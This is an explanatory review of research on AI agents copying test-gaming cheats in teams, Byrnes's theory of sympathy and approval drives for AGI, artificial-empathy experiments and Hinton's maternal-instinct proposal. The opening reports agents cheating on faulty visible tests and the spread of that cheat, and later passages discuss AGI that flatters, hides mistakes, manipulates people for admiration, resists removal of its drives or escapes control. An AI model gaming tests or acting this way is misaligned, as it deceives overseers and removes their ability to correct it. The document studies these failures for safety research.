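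Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures below are all for that model, but they come from several experiments with slightly different instructions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
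| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated, although the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, according to which a submission counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

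The accepted cheat could have influenced agents by showing them that cheating was allowed or by showing them how to do it, and there is evidence for both. Changing only the label on the same code changed how many agents copied it, and agents often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their choice. But most agents copied a cheat even when an automatic label marked it as rejected, which is hard to explain if they were only looking for permission. Every honest solution had failed, and the cheat was the only code in the record that passed.

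"Accepted" in effect marked success, and copying the successful is normally a good rule. The rule failed here because the test for success was faulty. It would also mislead a person who joined a firm where the top salespeople all lied to customers.

#### How far it spread

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On one problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the cheat appeared, and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

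The example sometimes affected agents even after it was gone. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, although the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%). The influence therefore seems to have lasted mainly through the text of the conversation. It could last much longer if developers trained later models on the work that such teams had accepted.

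#### What reduced it

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When a cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. A second warning reduced cheating further. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A message in which the cheater recommended the cheat had no effect, so in these experiments seeing a cheat influenced agents more than having it recommended to them.

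Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This resistance may not hold for Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest agent could not pass any of the problems. The results are strong evidence that an accepted cheat can spread through a team, but they do not show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

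Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests and honest agents' warnings have reached the team. Testing each agent alone would miss the problem, because the model cheated in only 7% of cases without a bad example in view but in 94% with one. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that yet.

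## Sympathy and the wish for approval

Vaid's agents copied a cheat most readily when the record marked it as accepted. People, too, follow what others accept, partly because they enjoy approval. Most also care whether the people around them are happy. Steven Byrnes thinks one inborn circuit produces both motives, and he has spent several years working out whether engineers could build something like it into an AGI.

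Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* divides empathy into sharing another person's feeling, understanding it, and wanting to do something about it. A con artist needs only to understand what the victim feels. Byrnes's theory is mainly about the desire to act on another person's feeling.

### Four rewards from one circuit

Sympathy Reward is Byrnes's name for the reward a person gets from believing that someone they like feels good. A person gets Approval Reward from believing that someone they like thinks well of them. Both have a negative side, so a friend's pain or contempt is unpleasant. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes adds two reversed forms that apply to enemies.

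| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The other person is thinking about something else | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good |
| The other person is thinking about oneself | Approval Reward: their good opinion feels good | Provocation Reward: upsetting them feels good |

All four depend on how the other person seems to feel, which may not be how they actually feel. They can also come from thought alone. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased then, even when alone.

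Byrnes would leave the two enemy rewards out of an AGI. A machine could still oppose a bully because it cared about the victims. But he thinks a machine with no spite of its own might be unable to recognise spite in people, so it might need a very small amount, perhaps only during training.

### How the circuit would work

Byrnes proposed the circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose Ana's colleague Tom turns to her, looking upset. Inborn detectors in her brainstem respond to his face and voice and switch on a signal in her steering subsystem that roughly means she is attending to a person. Her Thought Assessors, which learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions, can later switch on the same signal when she merely thinks about Tom.

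The signal shifts Ana's attention from lunch to Tom and, for a fraction of a second, disconnects her cortex's model of bodily feelings from her own body. Signals from her body normally constrain that model. Without them, it settles into whatever state best fits her other thoughts, which are now about Tom. He looks upset, so the pattern for being upset becomes active.

A Thought Assessor has learned from Ana's own life that this pattern goes with displeasure, so it sends the steering subsystem a signal for displeasure. Its learning has to pause while she attends to Tom. Otherwise it would learn that the pattern often occurs when she is fine, and her sympathy would fade. The steering subsystem also has a signal that she is attending to a person, and the two signals together mean that the person is displeased.

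A different assessor uses what Ana sees to predict how meeting Tom will affect her. If Tom is a bully, it predicts stress even when he is cheerful. Her brain can therefore register her own reaction to Tom separately from his apparent mood. But the steering subsystem has no concept of a saxophone, so it can't react directly to Tom looking at one. On this theory, inborn social motives respond only to what other people seem to feel.

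Two more quantities set the size and direction of the reward. One runs from enemy to friend. The other is arousal, a brief jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. In simplified form:

reward = how the person seems to feel × friend or enemy × arousal

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the parts combine.

| Situation | Their feeling | Friend (+) or enemy (−) | Arousal | Reward |
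|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boss one likes is pleased | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A neighbour one likes equally is pleased | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| A close friend is in pain | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| An enemy is in pain | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Byrnes explains the wish for approval with the same circuit alone. The circuit responds most strongly when someone looks Ana in the eye or speaks to her, and that person is usually thinking about her at the time. If they feel good, they often feel good about her, so she comes to want people to feel good about her in particular.

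This could also explain why some people want admiration much more than they care about others' happiness. If Ana's arousal jumped only at strong cues such as eye contact, she would learn mostly from moments when she was the centre of attention. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people instead react strongly to faint cues and find eye contact overwhelming, so they avoid it and may end up with ordinary compassion but a weaker wish for admiration. He offers both explanations as guesses.

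### What neuroscience supports

Byrnes is sure about the inborn detectors and the assessors, fairly confident about the control of attention, and much less confident about how a simulated feeling leads to a reward. The neural evidence is patchy.

| Part of the circuit | Direct neural evidence |
|---|---|
| Inborn detectors for other animals | Good, although their exact location in the brainstem is uncertain |
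| A signal for attending to a person | None; Byrnes guesses that it is in the hypothalamus |
| A brief disconnection from one's own body | None |
| Simulation of another's feeling | Partial, from rats |
| A friend-or-enemy signal | None; Byrnes reasons from the paired cell groups for hunger and fullness |
| Arousal | Good evidence that a tiny brainstem area, the locus coeruleus, can change alertness within half a second, but none that this multiplies sympathy |

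The evidence from rats concerns the cingulate cortex, one of the places where Byrnes would expect to find the assessor that reads simulated feelings. In 2019, Maria Carrillo and colleagues found cells there that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it watched another rat get shocks. The next year, Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that gave sugar pellets. When a rat's preferred lever also began to shock a neighbour, many rats switched to the other one. They stopped switching when the researchers temporarily shut down the cingulate cortex.

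So another animal's distress can act as a punishment, and this involves a brain region that represents the rat's own pain. That fits the theory, but a rat might also switch levers because it dislikes the noise its neighbour makes. Byrnes raises the same doubt about experiments in which rats help each other. In one, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats would free a trapped stranger of a strain they had lived with, but not one of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed members of that strain but not of their own.

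It is hard to see what would refute the theory. Byrnes thinks people can't admire and condemn a rival at the same instant. A reader suggested testing this by measuring facial muscles, but Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. A better test, which nobody has done, would be to find the brain's face detector, trace the cells it connects to, and check them one at a time for the signal he predicts.

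### Minds without these motives

Psychopathy is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. Psychologists use the term for people who are callous and manipulative and feel little guilt, and usually diagnose it from an interview and a person's record. Byrnes writes of "sociopaths", meaning those with unusually low arousal. In his formula, low arousal shrinks every social reward. If arousal in the table's third row fell from 0.5 to 0.05, a close friend's pain would produce a reward of only −0.04. Hunger and the desire for comfort don't pass through this circuit, so they would keep their full strength.

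The result is a person who still wants things and can plan how to get them, but who values other people mainly as a means to those ends. The psychologist Martha Stout observed that the best warning sign of a sociopath is an appeal to pity. Byrnes's explanation is that asking for pity conflicts with most people's desire to be admired, whereas someone with almost no Approval Reward can ask for it freely.

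Laboratory studies support the idea that a person can understand others' feelings without caring about them. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands caressing, hitting or pushing one another away. While watching, the offenders showed less of the brain activity that went with feeling such touches themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders could simulate the feelings but did so less by default, which fits a theory that an automatic reflex starts the simulation.

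The evidence on arousal is mixed. David Lykken found in 1957 that psychopathic offenders were slow to learn to avoid electric shocks, as expected if little alarms them. But in a 1997 study by James Blair and colleagues, psychopathic prisoners sweated less than other prisoners at pictures of people in distress, yet responded normally to threatening pictures. This suggests a specific deficit in responding to other people's distress, whereas Byrnes's explanation requires a more general one.

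Psychopathy gives some idea of what to expect from a capable AGI with no social drives. The comparison probably understates the danger, because a psychopathic person is no stronger than anyone else and has to live among people who can punish them.

### From approval to pride

Approval Reward can support good behaviour even without an audience, because imagining a friend's admiration also produces a little reward. Imagining admiration is also quicker and easier than earning it. Byrnes suspects that most people do this constantly, perhaps thousands of times a day, often without noticing. He thinks this is what pride is. For example, a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans enjoys wearing them at home because, at the back of her mind, she imagines her friends seeing her.

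The same habit shapes what people regard as their real selves. Thinking about oneself partly means imagining how one looks to others, so thoughts about oneself feel good when they match what one's friends admire. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire readers, he will think of reading as what he truly wants and of his walks as restlessness. If his friends were hikers instead, he would regret the evenings he spent reading. His view of himself affects what he tries to change, so his friends' approval can influence his behaviour long after they have gone.

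### Why sympathy alone would be dangerous

Sympathy Reward makes a person want others to feel pleasure, whether or not they asked for it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that a powerful AGI with this motive alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or even replace humanity with whatever form of matter feels the most pleasure. People have a weak version of this motive, and Byrnes thinks it contributed to lobotomies, which doctors once performed on unhappy patients in the hope of relieving them.

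In his view, Approval Reward normally restrains people. A woman might expect her gloomy brother to be happier if she slipped an antidepressant into his coffee, but he would be furious if he found out, and she would not want to be someone who drugs her brother. Sympathy concerns only how he ends up feeling, while Approval Reward adds motives about how she acts, such as respect for his wishes and pride in being honest with him.

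An AGI that wanted only approval would instead tend to flatter people and hide its mistakes, as people do when they want to impress. Byrnes therefore wants an AGI to have both sympathy and a wish for approval, in a balance he can't yet specify.

### Hard cases

#### Care that misses people, or reaches teddy bears

Sympathy fails when a person doesn't notice someone, doesn't see them as a person, regards them as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believes that they are fine. Sympathy can also be painful, which gives people a reason to avoid it. Someone pained by a beggar's distress can find relief by giving him money or by crossing the road. Byrnes thinks that pride in being compassionate is part of why people don't look away more often.

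Sympathy can also extend too far. People grow fond of teddy bears, and in 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help LaMDA, a chatbot he believed was sentient. Byrnes counts this as misplaced sympathy. An AGI that made such mistakes on a large scale could give toys resources that people need.

A designer would have more control than evolution did. Engineers can already build good detectors for human faces and speech, and they could prevent the friend-or-enemy quantity from turning negative. Byrnes leans towards tuning an AGI to care about people specifically, and relying on people's concern for animals to protect animals. But he adds that people want animals treated well mostly when it requires no sacrifice, and an AGI that deferred to people would presumably accept factory farming.

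Detectors also don't settle the matter for long. A person may think of bees as little machines until he reads an essay about them or his friends start to care about them. An AGI would read and think far more than a person does, and it would have the same incentive to conclude that those whose suffering is inconvenient don't count.

#### Honesty when nobody could find out

Byrnes argues both sides of the remaining cases as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that Byrnes himself stays honest because, when tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, and he pictures this because getting caught is possible. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would stop it from lying. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes called a broader version of this problem probably his biggest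 worry about the whole approach. He worries that human social instincts may have good effects only in someone who lives at human speed, in a society where others can push back.

The optimist replies that fear of discovery doesn't fit the details. Byrnes feels bad about lies that the listener wouldn't mind, yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He seems to be protecting his picture of himself as honest. Gut feelings can also persist when a belief contradicts them. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a large spider inside may still feel afraid, despite knowing that the spider can't get out.

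The optimist's political example is weaker. Lee Kuan Yew led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee also detained opponents without trial, and he still had to deal with voters and stronger neighbours. Byrnes concludes that honesty can survive a large imbalance of power but won't automatically. Byrnes's evidence is largely one unusually scrupulous man's introspection, so it shows at most that such a motive is possible.

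#### Brainwashing people into admiration

An AGI that wanted as much admiration as possible could get it by altering human brains so that people adored it. The pessimist points out that some writers explain most human behaviour as a search for status, and that a machine with the same motive and enough power would have no reason to limit itself to earning that status.

The optimist answers that people also want to deserve the admiration of someone who can't give it. A Christian may ask what Jesus would think of her, and a child may want to be worthy of a cartoon hero. Neither can gain anything by brainwashing the judge. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that scores plans by its present reward function, so it has no incentive to rewrite that function.

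The pessimist's best reply is that imagined judges may need support from real ones. People who live in isolation, or with unchecked power, often lose good judgment. If pride fades without occasional approval from real people, a machine would keep seeking that approval and could manipulate people to get it. Byrnes hopes that this dependence comes from a feature of the brain that an engineer could change, but the pessimist doubts it.

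#### Slow erosion of norms

Suppose an AGI wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to follow society's rules. The rules prevent it from forcing heroin on anyone, but it could make each generation slightly more comfortable with artificial bliss, without breaking any rule, until the rules no longer forbade what it wanted. The pessimist expects the AGI to achieve its goal this way because norms can change while the goal stays fixed.

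The optimist objects that this argument makes the AGI's conscience oddly short-sighted. A machine clever enough to reshape a culture could notice what it was doing, and if it took pride in respecting people, it would disapprove of the whole pattern as well as any single step. Human norms drift because nobody is in charge of them, but a single AGI could look ahead to where its actions were leading.

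The optimist adds that very weak sympathy would do nothing and extremely strong sympathy would override every other motive, so some strength in between should influence behavior without taking over. The pessimist is right to accept this only partly. Sympathy that is always outweighed by other motives this year could still prevail over several centuries if it always pushes in the same direction. Byrnes now regards norm erosion as a possible failure rather than a fatal flaw in principle.

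### Two routes to a virtue

Much therefore depends on what the AGI is proud of. Byrnes describes two ways people come to value a trait. A man may take up wine because his friends admire wine experts, and feel proud as he becomes one. Or he may love the taste first, then warm to people who share his enthusiasm, come to admire them, and feel proud of resembling them.

A wish for approval looks easier to engineer, because a designer could choose whose approval the machine wants. But approval, like a grade, can teach a machine to sound honest instead of being honest. If a supervisor approves of 100 answers, of which 90 are honest and 10 are pleasant falsehoods, the goal of sounding honest fits all 100 approvals, while the goal of being honest fits only 90.

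Byrnes prefers to start from a desire, such as an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding things. This alone would not make an AGI safe, since any agent with goals benefits from knowledge, but he hopes it would grow into pride in being honest and clear with other people, as he thinks it did in him. He isn't sure how that happens, but people's own excitement may affect how they imagine others' reactions. He describes a boy who begs an uninterested adult to watch him win a video game and beams afterwards. If that effect depended on a false belief about the adult, an intelligent machine would correct the belief and the pride might disappear. Byrnes now leans towards a mechanism that needs no false belief.

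Byrnes has in mind an AGI that would resemble a blunt, nerdy researcher. It would study the dangers from other AGIs, tell people what it found even if they didn't want to hear it, and leave the decisions to them. He compares this with an AGI that acts on its own conclusions, which would need a much more exact idea of what is good, and with an obliging assistant, which he expects to become a flatterer. He assumes that someone has already built brain-like AGI and that rivals are at most a year or two behind, so there would be little time for anything else.

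Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but expects it to fail. People might ignore the machine's advice. If it cared too little about the future, it would work on the wrong questions, and if it cared too much, it might escape and take control. He also admits that nobody designing a mind from scratch would think of such a roundabout way to make it honest. A love of understanding doesn't guarantee honesty in people either, since a scientist can be fascinated by a problem and still hide data that contradict her answer.

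### Should gut reactions keep changing?

Gut reactions about other people can also be updated too much or too little. A machine that keeps learning may come to exploit flaws in its lessons, but if it stops learning, its old reactions may no longer fit the world. For instance, a dislike of deceiving people might give no clear guidance to a machine that could edit people's memories with their consent.

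Byrnes long went back and forth between the two options because both have drawbacks. He now leans towards continued updating, mainly because people already live that way. A machine that mostly thinks and talks would also delay the strangest situations, since it would consider new technologies before anyone built them. This helps only partly, because philosophy alone can upset a person's concepts. Byrnes relies on the machine to foresee such changes and protect what it values. He once thought that halting the updates would itself make a machine less ruthless, but he now thinks it produces something more like a phobia than kindness.

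### Experiments with artificial sympathy

Nobody has built Byrnes's circuit, but several researchers have built simpler systems that share part of it. Their results are relevant to a disagreement about whether a special circuit is necessary.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that some empathy should arise by default. A brain learns to predict reward from situations, and seeing someone else burn a hand resembles burning one's own, so some of the bad feeling should carry over. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations are not very alike, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, as when someone loves feta and dislikes tofu. He argues that the brain would soon unlearn any feeling that carried over by accident, because seeing another person's burn doesn't hurt.

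#### Mirror-neuron patterns

*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) looked for shared representations in small networks that had no special circuit. Mirror neurons, which neuroscientists first found in monkeys, fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. In Wyrick's game, Frog and Toad lose energy as they cross rough ground. A player with no energy is stuck, and the game can't advance until both players move. Frog can give up one unit of energy to give Toad two.

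Wyrick trained networks on about six million positions, each labelled with roughly the best move for Frog, and saved more than 3,500 versions from 50 set-ups. Wyrick scored each artificial neuron by how much its activity rose when Frog was stuck or when Toad was, whichever rise was smaller. In one network, which chose the labelled move in 92% of test positions, a neuron's average activity was 0.005 when neither was stuck, 0.048 when Frog was, 0.040 when Toad was, and 0.101 when both were. In an example Wyrick plots, the average score peaked early in training and then fell as the network got better at the game.

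The decline fits Byrnes's expectation that accidental overlap fades with learning. The overlap may also have arisen because the game used the same code number for a stuck Frog and a stuck Toad, so a neuron that merely detected that number would count as a mirror neuron. The networks received no rewards and learned to copy labels for when to help, and helping Toad also got Frog moving. The experiment therefore concerns how a network represents distress and doesn't include the part of Byrnes's circuit that makes distress matter.

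#### Blurring self and other

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio deliberately created the overlap in language models. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), they took pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or someone else, and trained models to process both in nearly the same way. They then tested the models with a story about a burglar who wants the more valuable of two objects and asks which room to go to. After the training, the rate at which Mistral-7B sent him to the wrong room fell from 73.6% to 17.2%, and the rate for a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, fell from 100% to 9.3%.

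These are large effects from a simple change. But telling a burglar where the valuables are is honest without being kind, and a model that confuses itself with the burglar might name that room simply because it would want to go there itself. Byrnes's circuit, by contrast, works only if the brain marks a feeling as someone else's. It also adds a reward, which this training didn't.

#### Agents that share a need

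Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man came closer to Sympathy Reward in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Their simulated agents learned to keep their own energy near a set level. In some versions an agent could observe its partner's energy, and in others the partner's state directly affected the agent's own. Across three small environments, agents helped their partners only when there was this direct effect.

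Knowing that a partner needs food does not by itself reward an agent for sharing. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reducing the square of its food shortage. It is one unit short, its partner is four units short, and it has one unit to eat or give away. If only its own shortage counts, eating earns a reward of 1 and giving earns 0. If half of the partner's squared shortage also counts, eating still earns 1, but giving earns 3.5, which is half the drop from 16 to 9.

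The agents that could only observe resemble Byrnes's sociopaths, who know how others feel without being moved by it. The coupled agents have sympathy, but their designers created it through a connection that no animal has. A brain can't read another's energy level directly and has to infer it from a face or a voice, and most of Byrnes's circuit exists to solve that problem. Sympathy was also the coupled agents' only social motive, so nothing in the design would stop a more capable version from force-feeding its partner.

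#### Approval that outlasts the caregiver

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied something like pride. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 points of reward for each step forward, and a "caregiver" gave it 0.4 for reaching a green square, so a four-step trip earned 0.22. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the same trip lost 0.18. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square.

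A second agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train a network that predicted them. When the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced the rewards, and the agent kept performing as well as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training on grids with one obstacle, it could also learn on grids with five, where it did about as well as an agent still getting the real rewards.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then tried a helping task. The caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached the square, which could happen only if the agent moved a boulder. After the caregiver left at 2,400 rounds, the agent with the internal network kept moving boulders for the other player, while the agent without it stopped.

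This is the closest of the four experiments to Approval Reward, since a learned prediction of approval keeps working when nobody is watching. But the caregiver's approval was just a number. The agent didn't have to infer anyone's feelings and couldn't deceive or persuade the caregiver, so the experiment doesn't test Byrnes's hard cases.

When the network had trained on only a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the square less and less often. In one example it went round in loops. Full training would not remove every such problem, because much depends on what the caregiver chooses to praise. Rewarding the agent as soon as it moves the boulder, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note might seem more natural, would teach it to move boulders whether or not anyone needed to get past.

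## Parental care and kinship

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, a caregiver taught a machine to help and then left. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, would make the machine the caregiver instead. At an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts.

Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton thinks companies can't keep AI submissive, because machines much smarter than people will find ways around any control. He also expects intelligent agents to try to stay alive and gain more control, whatever else they want. His alternative is the relationship between a mother and her baby, which he called the only model of a more intelligent being controlled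 by a less intelligent one. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes his argument that most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. Hinton said he didn't know how to build such an instinct, according to Entrepreneur.

A baby directing its mother is a rare example of a less intelligent party directing a more intelligent one. Managers also often direct engineers who are cleverer than they are. But those engineers need their salaries, while a superintelligence might need nothing from people, so the mother is the more relevant example.

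Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was describing a simplified version of LeCun's own "objective-driven AI". He had already presented the idea in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). The machine could act only to achieve objectives people gave it, within guardrails built into its architecture. According to The Decoder, the guardrails include submission to humans and empathy, along with simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these guardrails to the drives of animals. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects such machines to be safe by construction and likens the risk to that of air travel.

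The rule about the knife is much easier to build than empathy, since a camera can detect a knife and a nearby person but not what would be good for that person. LeCun's two main guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict when a machine is ordered to hurt someone, because empathy would give it a reason to disobey.

Hinton has kept to his proposal. Asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really", according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026). He added that people must make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself". But he doesn't rely on instinct alone. *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (News.at, 2026) reports that he also called for carefully chosen training data and regulation in a Vienna lecture in October 2026. That month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating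 alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why parents care for their young

Biologists explain parental care with a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964. A gene variant that makes its carrier help another individual tends to spread if

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

Benefit is the recipient's gain in expected surviving offspring, and cost is the helper's loss. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same genetic variant as the helper because of shared ancestry. For example, an act of care that gives the recipient one extra offspring and leaves the helper with 0.3 fewer has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.3.

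| Recipient | Relatedness | Relatedness × benefit | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Grandchild | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.175 |
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

At this level of sacrifice, selection favours helping a child but no one else in the table. Parents care for children without doing this calculation, because they have circuits that respond to cues such as a baby's cry. These circuits also respond to children who aren't relatives, which is why people can love an adopted child as their own.

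An AI shares no genes with people, so engineers could copy the mechanism of care but not the selection pressure that maintains it. In animals, selection keeps removing mutations that weaken care. Without such pressure, a trait can decay, as eyes have in many cave fish. Copying software doesn't mutate it, but further training can change an AI's motives.

Hinton argues that an AI mother would want to keep her maternal instinct. This is plausible for agents that judge changes by their present values, as some of Everitt and colleagues' agents do. But wanting to keep the instinct protects only against its deliberate removal, and retraining might weaken it without anyone intending it to.

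Hamilton's rule also suggests a danger, because two identical copies of a program have a relatedness of 1, like identical twins. If AI systems escaped human control, selection could therefore favour those that helped their copies at people's expense.

### A circuit for care in mice

Rodents mainly respond to young by nurturing, avoiding or killing them, according to *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area*. Virgin female mice usually care for pups, while virgin males often attack them. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* reports that after a male has mated and lived with a female, he carries stray pups back to the nest instead. The same animal can therefore switch from killing young to caring for them.

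The medial preoptic area, a region at the front of the hypothalamus, controls much of parental behaviour. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found that neurons there that produce the signalling molecule galanin often became active when mice looked after pups. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that destroying these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes, and that activating them with light stopped virgin males from attacking pups. *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour* adds that activating them also made mice retrieve and groom pups. Virgin females that lost the neurons began to attack pups, but mice with mating experience that lost them did not, so something else must restrain aggression in experienced animals.

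Hormones prepare the parenting circuit during pregnancy. Injections of pregnancy hormones can make virgin female rats behave like mothers. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* reports that how hormones act on the galanin neurons is critical to the onset of parenting. Two of the hormones, oestradiol and progesterone, act through receptors that turn genes on and off, so their effects can outlast the pregnancy.

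These results support one of Hinton's assumptions, that care can change separately from intelligence, since a male can stop killing pups when a light comes on without becoming more intelligent. But care also requires cells other than the galanin neurons. *Novel aspect of oxytocin neurons mediating parental behavior and aversive burying behavior* (Xiong, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2024) reports that stimulating neurons that release oxytocin made virgin males act like parents. After the researchers destroyed some of another group of neurons, the same stimulation failed and the males neglected the pups.

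The circuit is also easy to disturb. *Gestational immune activation disrupts hypothalamic neurocircuits of maternal care behavior* reports that when experimenters activated the immune systems of pregnant mice, fewer of the mothers' galanin neurons later responded during pup retrieval. And carrying a pup to a nest is much simpler than understanding what an adult human needs.

#### Learning whom to attach to

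An animal also has to direct its attachment at the right individual. Chicks, like goslings, imprint on an object soon after hatching. In the 1980s, experiments by Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues separated the inborn and learned parts of imprinting. Chicks with no experience of a mother came to prefer a stuffed hen to a red box, apparently because of the hen's head and neck. Chicks that had spent time with the box could learn to prefer it. Damage to one region of the forebrain largely eliminated the learned preference for a box but spared the attraction to a hen.

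A machine could similarly start with a rough detector for people and learn about individuals later. But in imprinting the weaker party attaches to the stronger one, and Hinton's proposal requires the reverse.

Sheep are a closer model. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within a few hours of giving birth and afterwards drives other lambs away. Shepherds can often get a ewe whose lamb has died to accept an orphan by dressing it in the dead lamb's skin. Her attachment is strong and selective, but it depends on a smell that shepherds can fake.

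### Hard cases

#### When resources are short

Parents sometimes abandon or kill their young. Golden hamsters with large litters often eat some of the pups. In the 1770s, people left several thousand infants a year, many born to desperately poor parents, at the foundling hospital in Paris, where most of the infants died.

Hamilton's rule predicts that parental care will depend on conditions. If food is so scarce that care adds only 0.4 to a child's expected offspring, the benefit to the parent's genes is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, less than the 0.3 expected offspring the parent loses by providing care. A faithful copy of maternal instinct would include this tendency to stop caring when conditions are poor. Engineers could leave it out, but a machine with other goals might still neglect people when caring for them interfered too much with those goals.

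#### When parent and child disagree

Even a devoted mother doesn't give a child everything it wants. The biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1974 why natural selection should produce this conflict. A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Selection therefore favours a child that gives harm to a full sibling half the weight of harm to itself.

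Suppose each month of nursing does 1 unit of harm to future siblings by delaying the next pregnancy, and benefits the infant less as it grows.

| Month | Benefit to infant | Balance for the mother (benefit − 1) | Balance for the infant (benefit − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 11 | 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| 12 | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 13 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The mother does best by weaning after month 11, but the infant does best by nursing through month 12. Young baboons and chimpanzees throw tantrums at about this stage. A machine that looked after billions of people would often have to refuse one person for the sake of others, and it would need a rule for doing this fairly. The conflict would be worse if the machine also treated later AI systems as its children.

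#### When an impostor begs

A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has grown to several times its own weight. Nick Davies and colleagues found in 1998 that the chick's rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers, which keeps the foster parents bringing food. Similarly, a program that imitated people in distress could divert the help of a machine designed to care for people away from those who need it.

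Arnon Lotem showed in 1993 that learning to recognise their own young could backfire on cuckoo hosts. A bird that learned from its first brood, and had only a cuckoo in the nest that year, would accept cuckoos and reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. A machine that learned whom to care for in a short early period could make an equally lasting mistake, so its designers would need to control that period closely and keep some way to correct what it learned.

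### Would people keep their say?

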